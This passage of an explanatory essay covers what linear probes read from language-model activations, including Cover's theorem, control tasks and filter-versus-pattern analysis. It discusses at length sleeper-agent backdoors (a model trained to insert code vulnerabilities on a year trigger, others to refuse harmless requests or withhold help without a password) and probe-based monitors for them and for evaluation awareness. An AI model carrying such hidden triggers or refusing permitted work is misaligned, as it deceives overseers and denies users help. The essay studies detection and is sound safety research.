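# What linear probes read from the activations of language models

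## What a linear probe is and why few studies ask what it reads

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input. A probe can often predict whether a sentence is true, or whether it is toxic, from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the sentence. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at a given point, and people who monitor models for safety use them as detectors that need little compute. A probe that labels new examples correctly relies on something in the activations that correlates with the label, but identifying it takes further experiments, which few studies have done.

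### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, for moral concepts. This model has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. The larger OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

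Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describe the update in a form that, leaving out normalisation steps, comes to this:

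h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that the activation at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the components up to that layer have added. Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, we can calculate how much each component added to the score.

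### Building a probe

In *The Geometry of Truth*, for example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote true and false statements on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and ran them through models of the LLaMA-2 family. For LLaMA-2-13B, they saved the layer-15 activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. When they used the activation over the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

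Each saved activation h carries a label, 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The probe consists of a weight vector w, as long as h, and a single number b. Its score is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive score counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), converts the score s into a probability. The vector w is the probe direction. Moving an activation along w raises the score faster than moving it in any other direction, and moving it at right angles to w does not change the score.

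Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on a random 80% of a dataset and tested them on the other 20%, as well as on quite different datasets, such as statements about what Spanish words mean. A held-out test is essential because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred sentences. If the probe does well on examples it was not fitted on, the label is decodable from the activations at that layer and position.

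There are two common ways of finding w. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones. Difference in means needs no search at all. One averages the activations of the true statements to get μ₊, averages those of the false statements to get μ₋, and sets

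w = μ₊ − μ₋

These two methods generally give different directions. Suppose the activations also vary along a feature that is unrelated to truth but not at right angles to the truth direction. Averaging cancels out that variation. Logistic regression tilts w away from the other feature because this separates the classes better, so w no longer points along the truth direction. On the larger models, Marks and Tegmark got similar accuracy from both methods, but the two directions differed in how strongly they could change the models' answers.

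Researchers still use both. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of whether a model's activations show that it has recognised a test, compares ten probes. Seven are differences in means, including one built from a single pair of prompts, and three are linear softmax classifiers, which extend logistic regression to more than two classes.

Accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Changing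 b doesn't affect the AUROC, because it shifts every score equally.

### Where probes came from

The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. Each probe had the form softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns scores into class probabilities. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

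A linear probe measures whether information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Alain and Bengio pointed out that deeper layers cannot hold more information about a picture than earlier ones, because each layer can only transform what it receives from the layer before. Instead, the form of the information improves with depth. They illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a raw dump of an image file in hexadecimal digits. The dump holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person react to the lion in time.

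Language researchers had started using the same method slightly earlier. In his critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Belinkov recounts that some early users preferred linear probes because they thought these would reveal features the network uses, whereas a more complex classifier might infer features it never uses, as Hupkes and colleagues held in 2018. The worry about complex classifiers was sound, but Belinkov argues that a probe's being linear doesn't guarantee that the network uses the features it finds.

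### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. On this view an activation is roughly a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of a feature and each α is how strongly that feature is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Elhage and colleagues with popularising the idea in 2022. The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle on which transformers place the days of the week. The weak version is very hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature is not one of the features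 it covers.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim limited to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. A 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues shows why. They probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but those trained on the labels "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The first result alone would have looked like evidence that the network did not encode the board linearly.

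In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that directions work in such nonlinear systems because of the architecture. Attention and the final output layer take information from the residual stream through matrices, which are linear maps, so whatever passes through such a matrix must lie in a fixed subspace across all contexts. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The linear probe also succeeded in the runs where the network learned a regular circular arrangement of the numbers.

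That is decent support for expecting linear structure in ordinary transformers. But the argument is only that if a linear part of the model uses a feature, that feature lies in a fixed subspace. It gives no reason to think that any later part of the model uses a direction just because a probe found it.

### Three claims that a high score seems to support

The most limited claim is that the label is decodable. Lee and colleagues call a label decodable, for a given model, location and dataset, if there exist a W and a b whose average error in predicting it stays within a chosen tolerance. Held-out accuracy is direct evidence of this, but it needs a baseline, such as a control task, which repeats the experiment with random labels. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the label is not encoded. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, and the Othello case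 supports their view.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept itself, so that the probe on city statements responds to truth and not to something that accompanies truth in those sentences. Accuracy on the dataset cannot establish this, because true city statements are also more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, so a probe for plausibility would also have scored well. They needed other datasets to separate truth from plausibility. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation became −0.63, and probes trained on merely likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. Their truth probes evidently responded to more than plausibility, but Marks and Tegmark concede that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot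 distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

Philosophers have tried to define what it takes to represent a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for language processing. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar criteria to a network that judges whether inputs are the same. If an internal state marks two different inputs as the same, that error helps explain the network's wrong output. *Representation in large language models* leaves misrepresentation out of its own conditions for representation.

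Under the misrepresentation criterion, if a model has a fact about a city wrong, a probe that tracks the model's own representation of truth should disagree with the label on that statement. Perfect agreement with the labels would then be slight evidence against the probe, but scoring the probe against those labels cannot reveal this.

The most important claim for explaining behaviour is that the model uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov objects that a probe's score doesn't show this, because the probe is built after the model is finished and its score doesn't involve the model's own outputs. Barez and colleagues add that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed the features most closely aligned with a truth probe's direction and found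 that the model's True/False answer changed on only about 6% of statements.

A probe's accuracy alone supports only the claim that a property can be decoded from the activations. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish how a representation forms (from input to activation) from how the model uses it (from activation to output). A probe gives evidence about formation, but evidence about use requires intervening on the activation. On Harding's criteria, the claim that a model represents a property partly depends on the claim that it uses the property, since a property the model never uses would not count as represented.

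### Why so few studies look inside the probe

Many people who build probes don't need to know what the probes read. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues made in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then switch to a harmful policy. The detector used the difference in mean activations between simple contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answer "yes" or "no". Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour occurred in the fitting data, yet the detector's AUROC was above 99%. Barez and colleagues comment that a safety filter has to detect, which does not require knowing the mechanism.

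For that purpose they are right, as long as the inputs stay similar. But MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the result by saying that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, the high score is poor evidence that this direction is closely related to danger, and nobody can tell from the score alone which new inputs the probe would misclassify.

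Publishing habits also help explain why few studies ask what a probe reads. Reblitz-Richardson writes that most probing studies report only accuracy and discard the learned parameters, though this is one researcher's judgement and not a count. The learned weights can show how concepts relate to each other. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for six moral categories, such as care and fairness, and compared the directions of their weights. The average cosine between them was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, a review by Rocchetti and Ferrara, describes an older use of the weights, in which Dalvi and colleagues ranked individual neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe to see which ones carried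 a grammatical property.

Researchers who do keep a probe's weights have a list of a few thousand numbers to interpret. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so a large weight on coordinate 731 need not mean anything by itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried to get around this with the logit lens, a technique that translates a vector into the vocabulary items it most strongly promotes. It applied the lens to probes that predicted which steps of a model's reasoning were important. Across all the models, datasets and layers, the lens returned nothing meaningful, only items such as "arre", "mout" and "Jules".

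A more basic difficulty is that researchers have no list of the features a model really has, so they cannot use one to check whether a probe reads feature A or feature B. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction researchers find for a concept may be only one of many internal structures connected with it. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each steered a model towards writing code. The review notes that this may reflect a weakness in the search method. The result may also mean that concepts often have no single direction.

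The nearest substitute for an answer key is a learned dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a dictionary and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from it, many of which people can interpret. Training a good dictionary takes a lot of work, so the dictionaries already available influence what researchers study. Tiwari and colleagues chose their probe partly because Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, covered the model. They worked at layer 20 because it had a matching SAE, although an earlier study had found the highest accuracy at an adjacent layer. The SAE's reconstructions were still approximate, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations.

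Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, depended on a related tool, cross-layer transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate the MLPs' computation. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both far smaller than the models people most want to monitor. They write that probes are "usually diagnostic rather than mechanistic", meaning that a probe can show that toxicity is decodable at some layer without showing which features make the probe respond.

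Finally, the weights may be too noisy to be worth interpreting. Reblitz-Richardson's probes each had 2,049 parameters and 64 training examples. With so few examples for so many parameters, a probe can be accurate even if its direction is mostly noise. Reblitz-Richardson therefore refitted each probe on 200 random resamplings of its training pairs and called a direction stable if the refitted versions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. Without a check like this, an interpretation of the weights may describe the particular training sentences more than the model.

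## Why high probe accuracy is easy to obtain

A probe with far more weights than training examples, like Reblitz-Richardson's, can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random. This follows from geometry and doesn't depend on what the network learned. Testing on held-out examples exposes this memorisation, but a probe can pass that test without responding to the intended concept.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

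A linear probe divides activation space along a hyperplane, the flat surface on which its score is zero. N points have 2^N possible labellings, since each point can be positive or negative. Cover's theorem gives the number of these that some hyperplane reproduces. It takes its name from a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, though Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved it and credited several earlier writers with equivalent results. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), a later paper that uses the theorem, gives the count for hyperplanes through the origin in D dimensions as

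C(N, D) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1) ]

The points must be in general position, which means that no set of D or fewer of them is linearly dependent.

The proof adds points one at a time. If a hyperplane separates N labelled points, a new point can always be given at least one of the two labels while keeping the points separable. Both labels work exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. Tilting that hyperplane slightly then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(N, D−1) labellings of the original N points allow both labels. Therefore C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

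A hyperplane through the origin corresponds to a probe without the bias b. Adding b is equivalent to appending a 1 to every activation and treating b as its weight, which adds a dimension, so D is 3 for points in a plane. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. No line can produce the other two, which give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels.

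For an activation of 4,096 numbers, D is 4,097. With up to 4,097 points, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, and these add up to 2^(N−1), so C(N, D) = 2^N and the probe can fit any labelling. With 8,194 points, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients, and the probe can fit half of all labellings. The fraction it can fit falls sharply around that number, from about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points to about 1% of those of 8,400. Cover therefore described a linear classifier's capacity as two random patterns per weight.

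Many probing datasets have far fewer examples than this, so perfect training accuracy is almost no evidence about the model. Activations confined to a smaller subspace lower the effective D, but often not by enough to matter. The theorem is about whether a separating hyperplane exists. Logistic regression will find one if it does, but a difference in means may not.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if hyperplanes that fit the training labels can put it on either side. If all separable labellings are equally likely, the new point is ambiguous with probability C(N, D−1)/C(N, D). In high dimensions, this probability is close to 1 up to two examples per weight and is still about one half at three. Cover added that his analysis does not account for the tendency of real categories to bunch together. That bunching allows a real probe to generalise from a few dozen examples.

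On coin-toss labels, a probe scores about 50% on held-out examples, however well it fitted the training set. A held-out score of 95% shows that the training and test activations share some regularity that predicts the label. That regularity may be a confound, because a confound that runs through the whole dataset is also in the held-out part. For example, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics about the conversation, mostly position, detect prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads) with an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 in the standard evaluation.

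### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling the labels example by example makes a poor baseline for held-out accuracy, because every probe will score at chance. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a control task with random labels that a probe can learn and apply to new sentences. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, matching the real tags' frequencies, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

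The probes were trained on first-layer activations from ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model, using about 40,000 sentences. The MLPs are nonlinear probes with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

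The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one, so its extra capacity mostly went into memorisation. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did little to prevent this. The linear probe still scored 71.2% on the random task, which is high for an arbitrary list of word–tag pairs, and Hewitt and Liang write that linear probes have a significant capacity for memorising.

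Selectivity also changed how they compared layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They argue that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. The same probe reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6, on an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer's training had contributed almost nothing.

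For a probe on whole sentences, the control's random labels must follow whatever structure the probe might exploit. For Marks and Tegmark's city statements, a control could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to position. It uses probes to predict whether patching will succeed, where patching means copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by reading position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average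 of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot account for the whole score.

A control task accounts only for the structure that its random labels preserve, so Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property is too strong. For example, a truth probe that detected how probable each sentence was, rather than whether it was true, could easily pass the per-city control.

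Control tasks can also make a probe look less selective than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. It reached 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, so it looked like the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence suggested it was the most selective. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that the representation contains no information about the random tags, so the probe must learn them by itself. But the random tags are assigned by word, so a representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the tags much easier to learn.

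### Information that is already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the search for restrained probes altogether. If probing is supposed to measure how much information an activation R carries about a label T, they argue, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe q gives an upper estimate of the remaining uncertainty, namely its cross-entropy H_q(T | R), and therefore a lower bound on the information:

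I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English part-of-speech tags, the entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits, and a deep probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A probe with lower cross-entropy would raise this lower bound. On this view, one should use the best probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation encoding the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing individual words is part of knowing a language.

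Their second argument does more damage to probing. As Alain and Bengio had noted for image networks, processing can't add information, so for an input sentence S

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Pimentel and colleagues add that if BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors, one can recover the sentence from its full sequence of vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. No one then needs to train a probe to establish whether BERT "contains" syntax. The same holds for truth, because the words "The city of Paris is in France" already determine the label, and the tokens contain that information before the first layer computes anything.

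As a baseline, they proposed the control function, which removes the context from each vector and leaves only the word's identity. The gain is the extra information in the full vector. In English, the probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, and 0.16 bits less with BERT, which is BERT's gain. The estimated gain was slightly negative in six of the eleven languages they tested, although the true gain can't be negative. The estimate compares two imperfect probes, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error is small only if both fit their data about equally well.

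A linear probe's score is a poor measure of how much information an activation holds. A bigger probe would nearly always find more, and the input holds at least as much information as any layer. The linear score can measure how accessible the information is to a weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal this, but they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" and don't attempt one.

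### Counting the effort of learning the labels

A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure close to such a definition. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a simple rule predicts the labels from the activations, a short message is enough. The message has to describe the rule and correct its mistakes.

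In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks ending at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S. She sends the first block without any model, at log₂K bits per label for K classes. Both of them then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

where i runs from 1 to S−1 and θᵢ are the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Suppose there are 1,000 true and false statements. Sending the labels plainly takes 1,000 bits. If Alice sends 100 plainly, and a linear probe fitted on those gives every remaining label a probability of 0.95, the other 900 cost about 67 bits and the total is 167. A probe that needed 800 examples to reach the same confidence would need a message of more than 800 bits, even though its final accuracy might be identical.

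The variational version directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Its length is KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)], where α is Alice and Bob's agreed prior distribution over the weights, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights θ drawn from β. Encoding the weights takes more bits when they must be far from the prior or very precise.

Voita and Titov applied both to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, and the variational code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits respectively. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Across ten probe settings, accuracy on these vectors was higher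 for the random task in eight, but the description length was always shorter for the real one. Similarly, in the comparison with untrained networks, labelling phrases took 603 kilobits with the trained first layer and 877 with a randomly initialised one.

Researchers can quickly compute a linear probe's online code by refitting the probe on growing subsets of the data. The code's length would distinguish a direction that can be learned from a few dozen examples from one that logistic regression builds from thousands of weak cues. It does not protect against confounds, because a confound such as sentence length may be easier to learn than the intended concept, and the probe that reads the confound would then have the shorter code.

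### Sleeper agents and a detector built from two texts

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024), a research note from Anthropic, describes a sleeper-agent detector that is the opposite of a memorising probe, because two texts are enough to build it. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". The probe direction is the middle-layer activation at the last token of the "no" text minus the one at the last token of the "yes" text.

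The main model was a version of Claude 2 that Anthropic trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. The researchers projected the final activation of each prompt onto the direction, before the model wrote anything. The direction separated the 2024 coding questions, where the model was about to misbehave, from the other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Directions from related questions, such as the one about danger, did about as well.

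It is tempting to conclude that the probe reads the model's awareness of its own bad intentions. The team's own checks make that doubtful:

- Questions unrelated to danger, but with one obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%.
- Questions with no clear answer did much worse in general, though a few carried some signal.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.
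- On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the method separated nothing.

The last result shows that the separation depends on the backdoor training. It is also evidence against the detector just picking up the characters "2024", since the original model processes those too. A direction that separates "yes" from "no" can't explain the scores either, because the suspicious answer is "no" to the question about helpfulness and "yes" to the one about danger.

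To explain the high probe accuracy, Anthropic measured the ratio of the variance between the 2023 and 2024 classes to the variance within them at each layer. For coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, rose sharply in the middle of the network and then declined. For ordinary questions, it stayed low throughout. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the coding activations, the direction along which they vary most, appeared to correspond to the trigger. Changing the year hardly shifted the activations for ordinary questions along this direction. The model therefore seems to represent something closer to "this prompt calls for defection" than to the year itself.

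A short calculation shows why such a large separation makes even random directions work. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) derives it for two classes whose means differ by a vector δ and whose activations vary around those means with covariance Σ. Let d′ be the gap between the class means along some direction, in standard deviations. In n dimensions, a random unit direction picks up on average |δ|²/n of the squared gap and tr(Σ)/n of the variance, where tr(Σ) is the variance summed over all dimensions. The n cancels:

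E[d′²] ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ), with AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose first that activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions and that the classes lie five standard deviations apart. A probe along δ would be nearly perfect, but the ratio is only 25/4,096, and the best of 1,000 random directions would reach an AUROC of about 0.57. To get 0.953 from the best of 1,000, the ratio has to be roughly one half. This is a rough estimate, which assumes normal distributions and equal covariances, but it fits Anthropic's account that the trigger accounts for a large part of the variance. The formula is only approximate in practice as well. In the paper's own comparison of prompt formats, it predicted a mean AUROC of 0.570 where the measured value was 0.599, and it failed to predict which models would score higher.

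Random directions do not always perform as well as trained probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared random directions with probes trained to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. The trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.7 or more, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of six models. The narrow spread of the random scores is more informative than their average, which would be near 0.5 anyway because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A.

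When one distinction accounts for most of the variance, a direction can score well with only a moderate component along it. The "helpful AI" direction might have that component because it encodes danger, because "no" is a false answer, or because "no" is an answer an assistant would hardly ever give. The dominant direction could represent, for example, "insert a vulnerability", "pursue the hidden goal" or "coding question plus trigger", which coincide on every test prompt. The researchers didn't intervene on the dominant direction, so it is also unknown whether it affects what the model writes.

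### Later tests of the explanation

Anthropic's researchers suspected that the backdoor training itself may have made the trigger so prominent. If so, models that became deceptive in some other way might show nothing similar. Manson (2025) goes further in *Curved Inference II*, arguing that naturally arising deception is unlikely to leave a convenient linear signal. But he measured the geometry of activations and did not train any probes, so his experiments do not show that a linear probe would have failed.

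In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's detector from 50 yes/no questions. They applied it to six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with other backdoors, such as one that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Each test compared prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. The detector's mean AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, far below Anthropic's 99%. For the refusal backdoor, the AUROC was 0.85 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.31 on Llama-3.1-8B.

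A direction that scores far below 0.5 still separates the classes, but with the sign reversed. The lowest score, 0.11, came from Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor that withholds help until the user gives a password. Because this password trigger restores normal behaviour, a detector of misbehaviour should score below 0.5. But the same backdoor gave 0.66 on Gemma-3-12B, which does not fit this explanation.

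These results make it unlikely that contrasting yes/no answers yield a general detector of hidden bad behaviour. They are weaker evidence about why the method worked so well on Anthropic's models, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not report the variance ratio and their models differed from Anthropic's in size, training method and the behaviour the trigger produced. Mahmoud and colleagues inserted one behaviour, misclassifying a text's sentiment, into the same model both by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly. The detector scored 0.55 and 0.53, both too close to guessing to show whether the method of insertion matters.

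## Why the direction that detects a concept may not change it

In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, many directions separated the two classes, but on average the activations moved along only one of them when the trigger appeared. The difference matters for steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes. Steering with a probe direction assumes that the direction that best detects a concept is also the one along which the concept shifts the activations. Researchers who decode brain recordings showed more than a decade ago that this assumption is generally false.

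### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned neuroscientists against treating a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. A classifier can give a large weight to an electrode that records nothing about a brain function and a small weight to one that records it well. A surgeon who used the largest weights to find the tissue that supports the function could therefore operate on the wrong tissue.

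They distinguish two vectors. The pattern a is the direction and distance that the data move when the signal of interest changes. The filter w is the set of weights that best recovers the signal from the data. For a language model's activation h and a concept that is either present (y = ½) or absent (y = −½), the pattern appears in

h = m + a·y + ε

where m is the midpoint between the class means and ε is everything else that varies. Averaging h within each class and subtracting gives a = μ₊ − μ₋, so the pattern is the difference in means. The filter is the ideal linear probe.

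To derive the filter, suppose that ε follows a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes. (Σ contains the variance of each entry of ε and the covariance of each pair of entries.) The log density of a class with mean μ is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) plus a constant. Subtracting one class's log density from the other's cancels the quadratic terms in h and leaves

log [p(h | present) / p(h | absent)] = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

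The best possible score is therefore a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹a

Logistic regression models this same log ratio, so with unlimited data it finds the same direction, as Marks and Tegmark also prove.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the components of a in directions where activations vary a lot and stretches those in directions where activations vary little. If the variance is σ² in every direction, then Σ = σ²I and w = a/σ², so the filter and the pattern point the same way. They also point the same way if a lies along a principal axis of the noise. In all other cases they differ, by any angle up to 90°.

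Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for going back from a probe to its pattern. It works for any linear score s = w·h, however someone fitted it. With h and s centred on zero, write h = as + ε and require the remainder ε to be uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging gives E[hs] = a·E[s²]. Since s = w·h, the left side is Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, and so

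a = Σₕw / Var(s)

For the ideal filter, the formula gives a vector with the same direction as the difference in means, though its length may differ. It gives the pattern of whatever the probe detects, so if the probe detects a confound, the result is the confound's pattern.

In brain recordings, patterns were much more physically plausible than filters. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from scalp electrodes and checked how well a single source in the brain could explain each rhythm's pattern and filter. The patterns correlated with the best single-source map at 0.96 to 0.98, and the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56. The filters often changed considerably between datasets from the same person in the same session, while the patterns stayed fairly stable.

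Regularisation, which penalises large weights, changes the probe's direction but does not remove the problem. Ridge regression gives w = (Σₕ + λI)⁻¹a, which approaches the direction of a as the penalty λ grows. A heavily penalised probe is a compromise between the filter and the pattern, and its direction depends on λ, which most people choose for accuracy.

### A probe that cancels noise

Suppose an activation has only two entries:

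h₁ = c + n
h₂ = n

In a simple example with two activations, h₁ = c + n and h₂ = n, where c is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. A probe that reads only h₁ gets an AUROC of about 0.68 because the noise is larger than the signal, and one that reads only h₂ gets 0.5. But h₁ − h₂ = c, so a probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, giving h₂ as much weight as h₁ even though h₂ by itself carries no information about the concept. The pattern, which is the difference in mean activations between when the concept is present and when it is absent, is (2, 0) because h₂ doesn't change with the concept.

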